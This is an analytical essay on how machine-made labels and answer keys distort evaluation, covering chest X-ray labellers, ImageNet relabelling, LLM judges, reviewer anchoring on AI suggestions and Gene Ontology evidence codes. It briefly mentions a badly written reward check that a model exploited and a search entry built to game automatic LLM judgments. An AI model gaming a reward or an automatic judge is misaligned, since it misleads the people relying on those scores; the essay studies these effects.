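Some verifiers use a test that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Running a program shows whether it produces the expected output, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work that removed faulty generated code by running it, and a system that used a symbolic reasoning engine to confirm solutions to Olympiad geometry problems.

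Such a verifier can be useful even if it rejects many right answers. Suppose a proof checker passes 0.1% of wrong answers and only 60% of right ones, because the model often fails to write its reasoning in the required format. Of the 700 right and 300 wrong answers in the pool, it would keep 420 right ones and, on average, 0.3 wrong ones, or about one error in 1,400. It would also discard 280 right answers. If those are mainly answers to hard problems, the student will see too few hard problems, though almost all the answers it does see will be correct.

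These checks confirm only what they test. A program can pass ten tests and fail on an eleventh input, and a valid proof may prove something slightly different from the required statement. A badly written check can be worse than none, as in the experiment where rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" ruined a model's arithmetic.

A second language model can also add evidence, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first. It may have learned from better sources, or the task may be easier to check than to do. But two models that learned from much the same web pages will probably share some errors, which no amount of agreement between them will reveal. Web-page filters provide even weaker evidence. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, has no source to check a page's claims against. Even a perfect verifier would not stop a student model from picking up traits from its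 teacher through acceptable outputs.

### Measuring what a pass is worth

Web filters still need to be tested on whether they pass accurate pages more often than inaccurate ones. Researchers could test this directly by taking 1,000 pages that experts had found accurate, changing one central fact in a copy of each while keeping the style the same, and scoring both versions. If the false versions passed as often as the true ones, passing would not be evidence of accuracy. Equal pass rates seem likely for the three classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested. The embedding model they share, which turns text into numbers for the classifier, can process only 512 tokens at a time, so an error further down a long page may not affect the score.

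Testing a filter on pages with changed facts would not show how accurate ordinary pages are. Experts would have to check random pages from every score level, including rejected ones, without seeing the scores. The analysis would also have to control for topic, because science pages might be both more accurate and more likely to pass, which would make the filter seem to detect accuracy when it was only detecting science. Training one model on the true versions of the changed pages and another on the false versions would show whether the usual tests detect the difference. If they didn't, gains on those tests would not show that a filter selects accurate pages either.

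For verifiers of generated answers, the two pass rates are enough, and developers can measure them on a gold-labelled sample of the generator's own answers. If the sample includes 300 wrong answers, a measured pass rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a useful verifier from one that passes 90% of everything. The sample should be large enough to give separate rates for each important kind of question. Developers would also need to repeat the measurement whenever they changed the generator, since Llama 3's poor performance on Llama 2's summaries suggests that a verifier's results with one model may not hold for another.

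## Whether tests can catch errors when the answer key is machine-made

Measuring how well passing a filter predicts that a label is correct requires gold labels, and many tests have none. As the example of 1,000 scans showed, a test scored against a machine-made answer key can rank a copy of the labeller above a model that is always right. Random errors in the key distort the ranking less, because they lower every good model's score by about the same amount. The clearest documented case of testing against machine-made keys comes from chest X-rays.

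### How reports became labels

ChestX-ray14 (from the US National Institutes of Health), CheXpert (from Stanford Hospital) and MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital) together contain more than 700,000 chest X-rays. Their builders used programs that labeled the X-rays from radiologists' prose reports, without analyzing the images themselves.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, describe the labeller they built, which later labelled MIMIC-CXR too. It handles 14 observations in three steps:

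1. It searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It applies rules to each mention. "No evidence of pulmonary edema" is negative, and "may represent mild edema" is uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. If the report never mentions the condition, the label is blank.

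The labeller's rules can produce wrong labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", although the labeller marked the patient as having pneumonia. They add that researchers often test models only against such automatic labels.

### How four answers became two

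Most image classifiers train on yes-or-no labels, so the four outputs have to be reduced to two, and blanks usually become "no". *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an expanded release of the Stanford data, has 2,806 images with a negative label for pneumonia and 195,843 with a blank. If blanks count as negative, about 99% of the "no pneumonia" labels mean only that the radiologist didn't mention pneumonia.

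"Uncertain" labels are harder to handle. In the original CheXpert training set, 4,576 studies were positive for pneumonia and 15,658 were uncertain. If code changes every "uncertain" to "yes", 77% of the resulting pneumonia cases will be ones originally labeled uncertain. Changing them to "no" instead mixes them in with 167,407 other studies. Either way, the training labels no longer show the radiologist's doubt, which is label laundering if nobody keeps the original value.

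Irvin and colleagues compared five treatments on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. Each score below is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
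| Counted as yes | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| Counted as no | 0.811 | 0.932 |
| Left out of training | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| Replaced by a model's own prediction | 0.833 | 0.939 |
| Kept as a third answer | 0.821 | 0.937 |

Counting uncertain labels as "yes" was the best rule for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, although only the atelectasis difference was statistically significant. The likely reason is a stock phrase, "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The labeller marks both conditions as uncertain, but radiologists who looked at the images often decided on atelectasis, so no single rule can be right for both.

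People who reused the data often chose one rule anyway. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) counted every "uncertain" as "yes" because that best matched the labelling of its other datasets. One of these had no way of detecting uncertainty, so the least informative dataset determined the label format for the rest. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) took more care in *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models*. They made separate "yes" and "no" versions of the labels from each of two programs and trained a model to weigh the four versions against one another.

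Even the "uncertain" labels were unreliable. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) compared the labeller's output with a radiologist's labels for 687 of the Boston reports. The labeller's F1 score for detecting uncertain pneumonia was 0.47, compared with 0.82 on the Stanford reports, and it found none of the 14 uncertain cases of an enlarged heart. MIMIC-CXR also has labels from a second program, NegBio, but Johnson and colleagues ran it with the first program's list of phrases, so both would miss any wording not on the list.

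### What radiologists see and what they write

A perfect reading of the report can still give the wrong label for the image. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest studies from the images and another group label them from the reports. They also ran the CheXpert labeller on the reports. The three sources produced very different counts:

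| Finding | Radiologists, from images | Radiologists, from reports | Program, from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 240 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 291 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 131 |

For "any abnormality", the two groups of radiologists had an F1 score of 0.69, but their agreement was no better than chance. One group called 728 studies abnormal and the other 683, and both called 489 of the same studies abnormal. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals would overlap on about 497. On this admittedly difficult selection, knowing that the report described something abnormal did not help predict whether another radiologist would find the image abnormal.

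Most of the disagreements were not mistakes. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the scan, so they tend to leave out old, unchanged or harmless findings. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared readings of the reports with readings of the images for CheXpert's 500 test studies and found other reasons. A report of "decreased pulmonary edema" relies on an earlier scan that someone looking at a single image doesn't have. In intensive care, reports often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. The average F1 score between report and image readings ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels.

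### Relabelling the same reports

Later researchers improved the labeller, mostly by training new models to imitate it. *CheXpert++* (2020) describes a neural network that matched the original program's labels 99.81% of the time. A clinician reviewed a sample of the disagreements, preferred the network's label in 59% of them and the program's in 28%, and thought both were wrong in the rest. A test that used the program's labels as its answer key would have counted each of those improvements as an error. *CheXbert* (2020) describes a model trained first on the program's output and then on labels from radiologists.

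Chambon and colleagues used CheXbert to relabel the whole Stanford collection. Its F1 score against radiologists' readings of the reports was 0.93 when run on the summary section, barely above the old program's 0.92. No version scored more than 0.44 against readings of the images. For this comparison, they counted "uncertain" as positive and blanks as negative. They warn that labels from reports may be unreliable for training image classifiers.

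Studies that use the data don't always repeat that warning. *CheXPoT* (November 2026), a study of a system that checks machine-written radiology reports, trains an image classifier on these labels. It cites their "high accuracy" as one reason for choosing the dataset. That description fits the 0.93 but not the 0.44, which is the figure that matters for an image classifier. The study also trains and evaluates within this one dataset for consistency, which makes results easier to compare but makes errors shared by the training and evaluation labels harder to see.

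Jain and colleagues tried to close the gap between reports and images. They trained an image model on report-derived labels, used it to label a second hospital's X-rays, and trained a language model to predict those labels from the reports. The resulting model, VisualCheXbert, agreed with radiologists' readings of the images better than radiologists who read the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1. However, the method ends with a statistical adjustment fitted to radiologists' image readings. The same kind of adjustment raised the original program's average F1 from 0.54 to 0.65, compared with 0.68 for VisualCheXbert. Most of the improvement over the original labels could therefore be achieved with a simple correction fitted to a few hundred gold-labelled studies.

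### Whether a different key changes the ranking

Low scores would matter less if every answer key ranked the models the same way. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, using 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without the images. Of the positive image labels, 59% were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative in the images.

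The researchers then ranked a range of image classifiers by each key. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96, where 1 means the same order. For atelectasis, it was 0.80 to 0.87. But among models trained on both images and text and then trained further on local data, the atelectasis correlation was only about 0.21. This group included several of the best performers, so switching keys could easily have changed which model someone chose.

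Radiologists made both answer keys, so the experiment measures the difference between reading reports and reading images, not the labelling program's own errors. It also doesn't show that the image key is the correct one. The two radiologists agreed closely when reading reports, but their agreement on atelectasis in the images was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance. Noise in the image labels may therefore explain some of the changes in the models' ranking. Some models may also have scored so closely that small changes reordered them.

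### When the judge is related to the teacher

Chatbot tests often have no fixed key, and an LLM judge compares two replies instead. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Suppose a generator G writes the training data, a student S learns from it, and a judge J scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs if

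average score of S from J, with J related to G > average score of S from J′, with J′ unrelated to G,

where J′ is just as good at judging quality. The answers are the same on both sides, so the excess has to come from something other than quality, such as a style that the student picked up from G and that J happens to favour.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the generator and judge can be related. They may be the same model, one may have been trained from the other or on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT. To measure how the relationship affects judging, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then compared pairs of these trained copies on two standard sets of questions.

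The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, the leakage score is 20%.

| Judges (each also taught one student) | Mistral students | Qwen students |
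|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row don't rule out a preference shared by both judges, because the measure only compares the judges with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same style, their leakage score would still be zero.

Leakage was smaller when the generator and judge were less closely related. With the GPT and Gemini pair and Mistral students, the leakage score was about 19% to 22% when the generator had been trained on the judge's outputs, 8.9% when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8% when they were older relatives. The score also varied with the training method, from 23.6% for students trained directly on a teacher's answers to 5.2% for those trained on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Mathematics questions showed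 the least leakage, presumably because good style rarely makes up for a wrong answer.

The judges mostly couldn't recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in detectable ways. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

It is less clear how much this distorts public leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they treat as GPT-4's students, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one where people vote. Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all the models in the study are now old. Developers also rarely publish the model ancestry that outsiders would need to repeat the comparison.

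### ImageNet and the tests built from it

Errors in one answer key can also spread to others. ImageNet's labels came largely from the search queries used to find the photographs, and crowd workers checked them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard validation set. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake, which the researchers confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

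The new labels raised some models' measured accuracy much more than others'. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, rose by only 0.05 points. The difference is clearest on photographs with one valid label. EVA-02 scored 97% to GPT-5.4's 81% when the old label was right, but 36% to GPT-5.4's 46% when it was wrong. This would be expected if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's recurring labelling errors along with its categories. But EVA-02 still leads overall, and the annotators saw models' suggestions while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards models like GPT-5.4.

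Volkov and colleagues also report that error rates in six benchmarks derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet, but this ratio compares the benchmarks' uncorrected labels with corrected ImageNet labels, not the original ones. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. This shared answer conflicted with the corrected ImageNet labels in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on which categories they included, and with the derived benchmarks' existing labels in 5% to 15% of cases.

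They attribute the excess to wrong labels. For ImageNet-V2, the excess is 11.15 − 4.74 = 6.4 points on 6,801 images, or about 436 wrong labels. They call this a lower bound, but it is one only if the two models are wrong together equally often on both sets. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the ratio of 5.8, because its builders chose photographs that fool classifiers. On the other hand, the method ignores every image on which the two models disagree, and labels may well be worse there. The estimate is good evidence that the derived tests contain many errors, but not that errors multiply by a factor of up to 5.8 when one benchmark is derived from another.

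### The dispute over search results

Search researchers disagree about whether a model should be allowed to write the answer key. To compare search systems, human assessors traditionally read the documents that the systems return and decide which are relevant to the query. A system scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top. The work is slow, so assessors never see most documents, and they often disagree with one another.

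Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues used both human and machine judgments to score 77 entries from 19 teams in the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation organised by the US standards agency NIST. The two resulting rankings correlated highly, and the researchers concluded that machine judgments could replace fully manual ones. If so, researchers could build tests for many more topics and languages than they can now afford.

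Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied that agreement on existing systems doesn't make the key safe for future ones. They submitted an entry designed to exploit the automatic judgments, and it received an artificially high score. NIST's Ian Soboroff has made a related objection, that using a model's judgments limits how good a system the test can recognise, because a search system that is better than the judge at finding relevant documents will look worse than one that copies the judge.

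A high correlation is also compatible with serious errors at the top of the ranking. Seventy-seven entries form 2,926 pairs. If the machine reversed the order of the best five entries and got everything else right, it would misorder only ten pairs, and Kendall's correlation, a common measure of rank agreement, would still be 0.993. Machine judgments therefore seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but the critics are right about the case that matters most for progress, whether a new system beats the best old one.

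### Designs that break the circle

The easiest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the student's training data. This removes the advantage that a judge gives to students trained on its own outputs, but not the mistakes that most models share. Choosing such a judge also requires knowing which model wrote the data.

A small test set labelled by experts is a stronger check than a machine-labelled one, even if the training labels stay machine-made. Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert this way. On four of five conditions, their image model did at least as well as the report-derived labels it had learned from, even when the researchers resolved every uncertain label in the labels' favour. This supports the view that training averages out many labelling errors. A test set with report-derived labels could not have shown this, because those labels would have scored 100% by definition.

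"Expert-made" can mean different things, though. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), which reports on a public competition, describes a "gold standard" set of 406 cases that people labelled from the reports. These labels can expose a labelling program's errors but not findings the reports leave out. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses radiologist-reviewed image labels for its tests, including 79 cases from another hospital system. With 79 positive cases, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is too wide to separate the leading entries.

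Experts can compare two models with fewer readings if they read only the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers on 10% of 10,000 scans, and one is two percentage points more accurate. Detecting that difference would take about 960 expert readings if the scans were chosen at random from the full set, but only about 100 if they were chosen at random from the disagreements. On the other 90% of scans, the two models are right or wrong together, so reading those scans doesn't help determine which is better. The experts shouldn't know which model gave which answer.

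Gold labels can also correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already decided. Neither telling the judge to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

Outcome checks test labels against separate evidence rather than another reading of the same evidence. Johnson and colleagues mention a Japanese collection of 247 chest X-rays in which later CT scans confirmed the lung nodules. Such confirmation is a better answer key than another opinion about the X-ray, especially for conditions on which radiologists rarely agree. But doctors order CT scans for only some patients, so the confirmed cases may not be typical.

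### Measuring the effect on current rankings

Researchers could measure how much machine-made keys affect today's rankings by scoring 30 current models on the same items with four keys: the existing machine key, labels from an unrelated judge, labels from a panel of experts who see neither, and outcomes where these exist. They would also need to split the expert-labelled items in half at random and rank the models on each half. If the machine and expert rankings differed no more than the rankings from the two halves, the machine key would be doing little harm. A larger difference, especially among the top five models, would mean that people are choosing models for the wrong reasons.

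The chatbot version of this test requires knowing which models' outputs each chatbot was trained on. Researchers could train students from several current teachers, have every teacher judge every student, and collect blind human votes on the same answers. Comparing the judgments with the human votes would reveal a preference that all the judges share, which Li and colleagues' score can't detect. If related judges departed from the human votes by only a point or two, people running leaderboards could ignore the problem. If the gap were nearer 20%, a leaderboard score would mean little unless the developer disclosed which models' outputs were used in training.

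## Whether human review makes a machine label independent

An expert-labelled test set is a check on a model only if the experts reach their own conclusions. In many pipelines, a model suggests a label, a person accepts or changes it, and the result enters the dataset as "human-verified". Such a label is independent of the model if the person would have chosen it after seeing a different suggestion or none.

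### What an approval is worth

Suppose radiologists review all 1,000 labels from the hospital labeller, of which 55 are wrong. They correct 17 of the errors, approve the other 38 and leave the right labels alone. The answer key improves from 94.5% right to 96.2%. The labeller's original labels differ from the key only on the 17 corrected scans, so the labeller scores 98.3%. A model that is always right differs from the key on the 38 missed errors and scores 96.2%, so the test still ranks it below the labeller.

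With yes-or-no labels, the perfect model scores higher only if the reviewers correct more than half of the labeller's errors. When reviewers mistakenly change correct labels, both models' scores fall by the same amount. How many errors the reviewers correct depends partly on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a first suggestion.

### Annotators who saw a model's suggestions

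*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, and a theme counted if at least three of five annotators chose it. A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston.

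GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. In most comparisons, assisted annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as unassisted annotators.

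Their labels moved a long way towards the model's:

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts with the theme "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of assistance, and the last two rows use the plain list. Of every 100 themes that GPT-4 suggested, a majority of unaided annotators left out 60, while a majority of assisted annotators left out 13 to 19. The suggestions therefore reversed roughly 70% to 80% of the decisions that people would otherwise have made against the model. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

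GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 score rose only because the answer key changed. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had shaped the key. A social scientist would also have drawn a different conclusion about the conversations, because "Basing decisions on data" went from the least common personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second.

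Some of the shift towards the model's labels may have been improvement, since the themes are a matter of interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed, and a suggestion can draw attention to something a reader overlooked. Without gold labels, the experiment can't show whether the labels got better or worse. Schroeder and colleagues also tested crowd workers rather than specialists, who might resist suggestions more. Agreement among annotators is usually a sign of reliability, but it can't show whether these labels improved, because it rises when everyone sees the same suggestion.

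### The errors that reviewers miss

When a task has known correct answers, researchers can count how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, and experts had already established the correct figures.

Reviewers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of rule errors, which they could recognize only by applying the definitions in the instructions. If a model made 100 typing mistakes and 100 rule errors, 18 typing mistakes and 69 rule errors would survive the review. Rule errors would then make up 79% of the mistakes in the "human-verified" file, up from half before review. Rule errors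 are also more likely to be systematic.

One of the tables contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of reviewers accepted it. On the tables that required this sort of knowledge, reviewers approved wrong figures more often than a correct one, so their approval was no evidence that a figure was correct.

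Some reviewers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other reviewers did. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, although Beck and colleagues present the drop in rejections mainly as a danger. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

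The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate errors caused by anchoring from errors caused by the difficulty of the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) included such a group in a study of people checking facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people who had no help.

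### Annotators who use models themselves

Annotators' labels can also depend on a model that their employer never showed them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how common this is, the 33% to 46% that Hansen cites. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, then used typing records and a text classifier to look for signs of language model use. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, and they cautioned that other tasks might give different results.

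More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with written answers in July and August 2025. They found signs of language model use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants, despite steps to deter it. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* also found much heavier use on Mechanical Turk, based on workers' own reports.

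These methods mostly check for pasted text or too few keystrokes, so they can't distinguish someone who had a chatbot write the answer from someone who had it fix the grammar. It is also unclear whether asking people not to use AI has an effect. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none appeared to. But at most four of the 50 in the comparison group had used it, so the difference could be due to chance.

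A majority vote gives good protection against copied model answers when few annotators use a model. If 9% of annotators copy the same model's answer, at least two of any three will be copying in about 2% of cases, and the copied answer then wins regardless of the third vote. If 80% copy, this happens in about 90% of cases, but the file still records three human opinions.

All these studies measured writing, and nobody knows whether similar shares of people use AI when they choose labels from a list. Clicking an option takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to cheat, but copying an AI's choice leaves no pasted text to detect. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

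Researchers who notice machine-written answers don't always mark them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, nine of whom admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. One hundred of the 155 had paid crowd workers for written answers, and 44 of those had seen signs of language model use. Twenty-five of the 44 had excluded at least some of the affected answers, 12 had kept some with a warning label, and six had kept some with no special treatment. In those six researchers' datasets, text suspected of being machine-written appears as ordinary human data. Undetected cases may be more common, since researchers with over five years' experience reported seeing model use more often than those with one or two years.

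### Where review improved the labels

Reviewed labels can be useful even when they are not independent. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project to identify what a text reveals about its speaker. The model found cases that people had missed. In one, the annotators had not marked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

Hu and Sharma (2026), in *Taurus*, tested whether review makes labels better for training. The reviewer in their study was a language model, Claude, so the results show what reviewing can repair and don't measure human anchoring. An automated program outlined the aorta, the body's main artery, in CT scans, and Claude inspected the outlines and edited them. Hu and Sharma then trained models on three versions of the labels and scored them by their overlap with human outlines of other scans, where 1 is a perfect match:

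| Training labels | Siriapisith scans | MosMedData scans |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.583 | 0.507 |
| Program, then review | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| Human | 0.975 | 0.804 |

Review clearly helped on the first dataset, but on the second the typical scan did not improve. The program had misread the body's orientation in 13 of the second dataset's 78 training scans, and the reviewer had no editing command that could fix this. Both sets of reviewed labels remained far worse for training than human labels.

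In a later version of the system, software checked for large errors that the program tended to make, then showed the reviewer, Claude, several possible corrections to choose from. This review improved 24 of 38 test cases and made five worse, whereas an earlier open-ended review had changed only 12. Hu and Sharma designed the checks after studying results on the same 38 cases, so the gain may be smaller on other cases. They have not yet trained models on the resulting labels.

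### Designs that keep the first reading independent

The simplest safeguard is to have people label each case before they see the machine's suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis.

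The system put a red flag on any finding to which it gave a confidence of at least 60%, which allowed the researchers to separate the influence of the flag from the content of the image:

| AI confidence | Marked present: AI shown first | Marked present: AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Findings just above and just below the AI's cutoff should look much alike. But radiologists marked those just above it as present more often, by 28 percentage points when they saw the AI's output first and by 15 when they saw it second. Their expertise therefore did not prevent anchoring, although they showed little sign of it for findings that needed urgent care.

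On the findings least open to dispute, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output first were right 62% of the time and the others 66%. When the AI was right, those who saw its output first did slightly better, at 96% compared with 94%. With so few participants, the four-point gap could easily be chance. The AI was also more accurate overall than either group, so showing its output first did not make the labels less accurate on average.

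Labelling before seeing the AI's answers took no longer than seeing them first, but reviewing the labels afterwards added little. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. A hospital that only wants accurate labels may therefore prefer to show the AI's answers first, but testing the AI requires the answers that people gave before they saw its own.

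Having an expert review only the cases where annotators and a model disagree is efficient, but it leaves their shared errors uncorrected. In *WhoSaidIt*, the annotators labelled first, and an expert then settled a set of cases chosen mainly because the annotators and the model disagreed. Suppose annotators and a model are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases and make the same mistake on 60. An expert who correctly settles the 80 disagreements produces an answer key that is 94% right, and the model scores 96% against it although its true accuracy is 90%. Sending the expert a random sample of the agreed cases as well would reveal the shared errors.

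A blind second reading of a random sample would reveal anchoring in a project that has already used model suggestions. If readers who see neither the suggestion nor the first label agree with the model much less often than the reviewers did, the reviewers were probably following it. Schroeder and colleagues' control group also worked blind, and comparing its labels with those of the other annotators showed how far the suggestions had shifted the others' labels.

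Reviewers' changes are also useful evidence if the file keeps the machine's label, the person's first label and the final label. Hu and Sharma saved every version of each outline, so they could later work out that most of Claude's edits in the first system made no difference and that two editing commands accounted for most of the gain.

Beck and colleagues suggest two further measures but did not test them. One group could judge the suggestions while another corrects the rejected ones, so that reviewers don't save themselves work by approving a suggestion. Project managers could also plant known errors throughout the work to measure how many each reviewer catches.

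### Planting wrong suggestions

An experiment could measure independence by varying the suggestions that reviewers see. Specialists would read scans with diagnoses confirmed by later tests. For each scan, they would be shown at random either no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one, with the wrong ones drawn from mistakes that current models make. If readers made a given mistake on 10% of scans unaided and on 12% after a model suggested it, reviewed labels would be almost as good as independent ones. If they made it on 40% after the suggestion, a "human-verified" tag would be little evidence that a label was free of the errors that matter most. With 1,000 readings in each group, the difference would have a margin of error of about three points. Training one model on the unaided labels and another on the reviewed ones, then testing both against the confirmed diagnoses, would show whether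 anchoring on the suggestions matters for training as well as for testing.

Detecting hidden chatbot use in multiple-choice work requires a different test. Employers could include questions to which popular models all give the same wrong answer, one that people rarely choose. The share of annotators who chose that answer would indicate how many were copying from a model.

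## Whether provenance records survive when datasets are reused

Saving the machine's label, the reviewer's first answer and the final label helps only people whose copy of the dataset includes all three. People who copy a dataset choose which columns to keep, and a status tag is easy to drop because most training code runs without it. Biologists have attached such tags to their labels for more than twenty years, so their databases are a good place to see how the tags get used and lost.

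### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Each annotation links a gene or protein to one term, such as a chemical activity or a place in the cell. It also has an evidence code, which gives the type of support, and a reference to the paper or method behind it. The code IEA, short for "inferred from electronic annotation", marks labels that a program assigned without a curator looking at each one. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, reported that such labels made up more than 98% of annotations.

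According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology*, IEA is the only code that doesn't involve a curator. A later list by the consortium that runs the database is less tidy. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023*, give the level of review for each combination of code and reference, including these:

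| Code | Basis of the label | Did an expert review each label? |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test | Yes |
| HDA | A laboratory test run on many genes at once | No |
| IBA | Experiments on related genes, placed on an evolutionary tree | Yes |
| ISO | The equivalent gene in another species | Depends on the reference |
| IEA | A rule that experts wrote | No, only the rule |
| IEA | A machine-learning model trained on curated labels | No |

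A user who keeps the code but drops the reference can't tell the last two rows apart.

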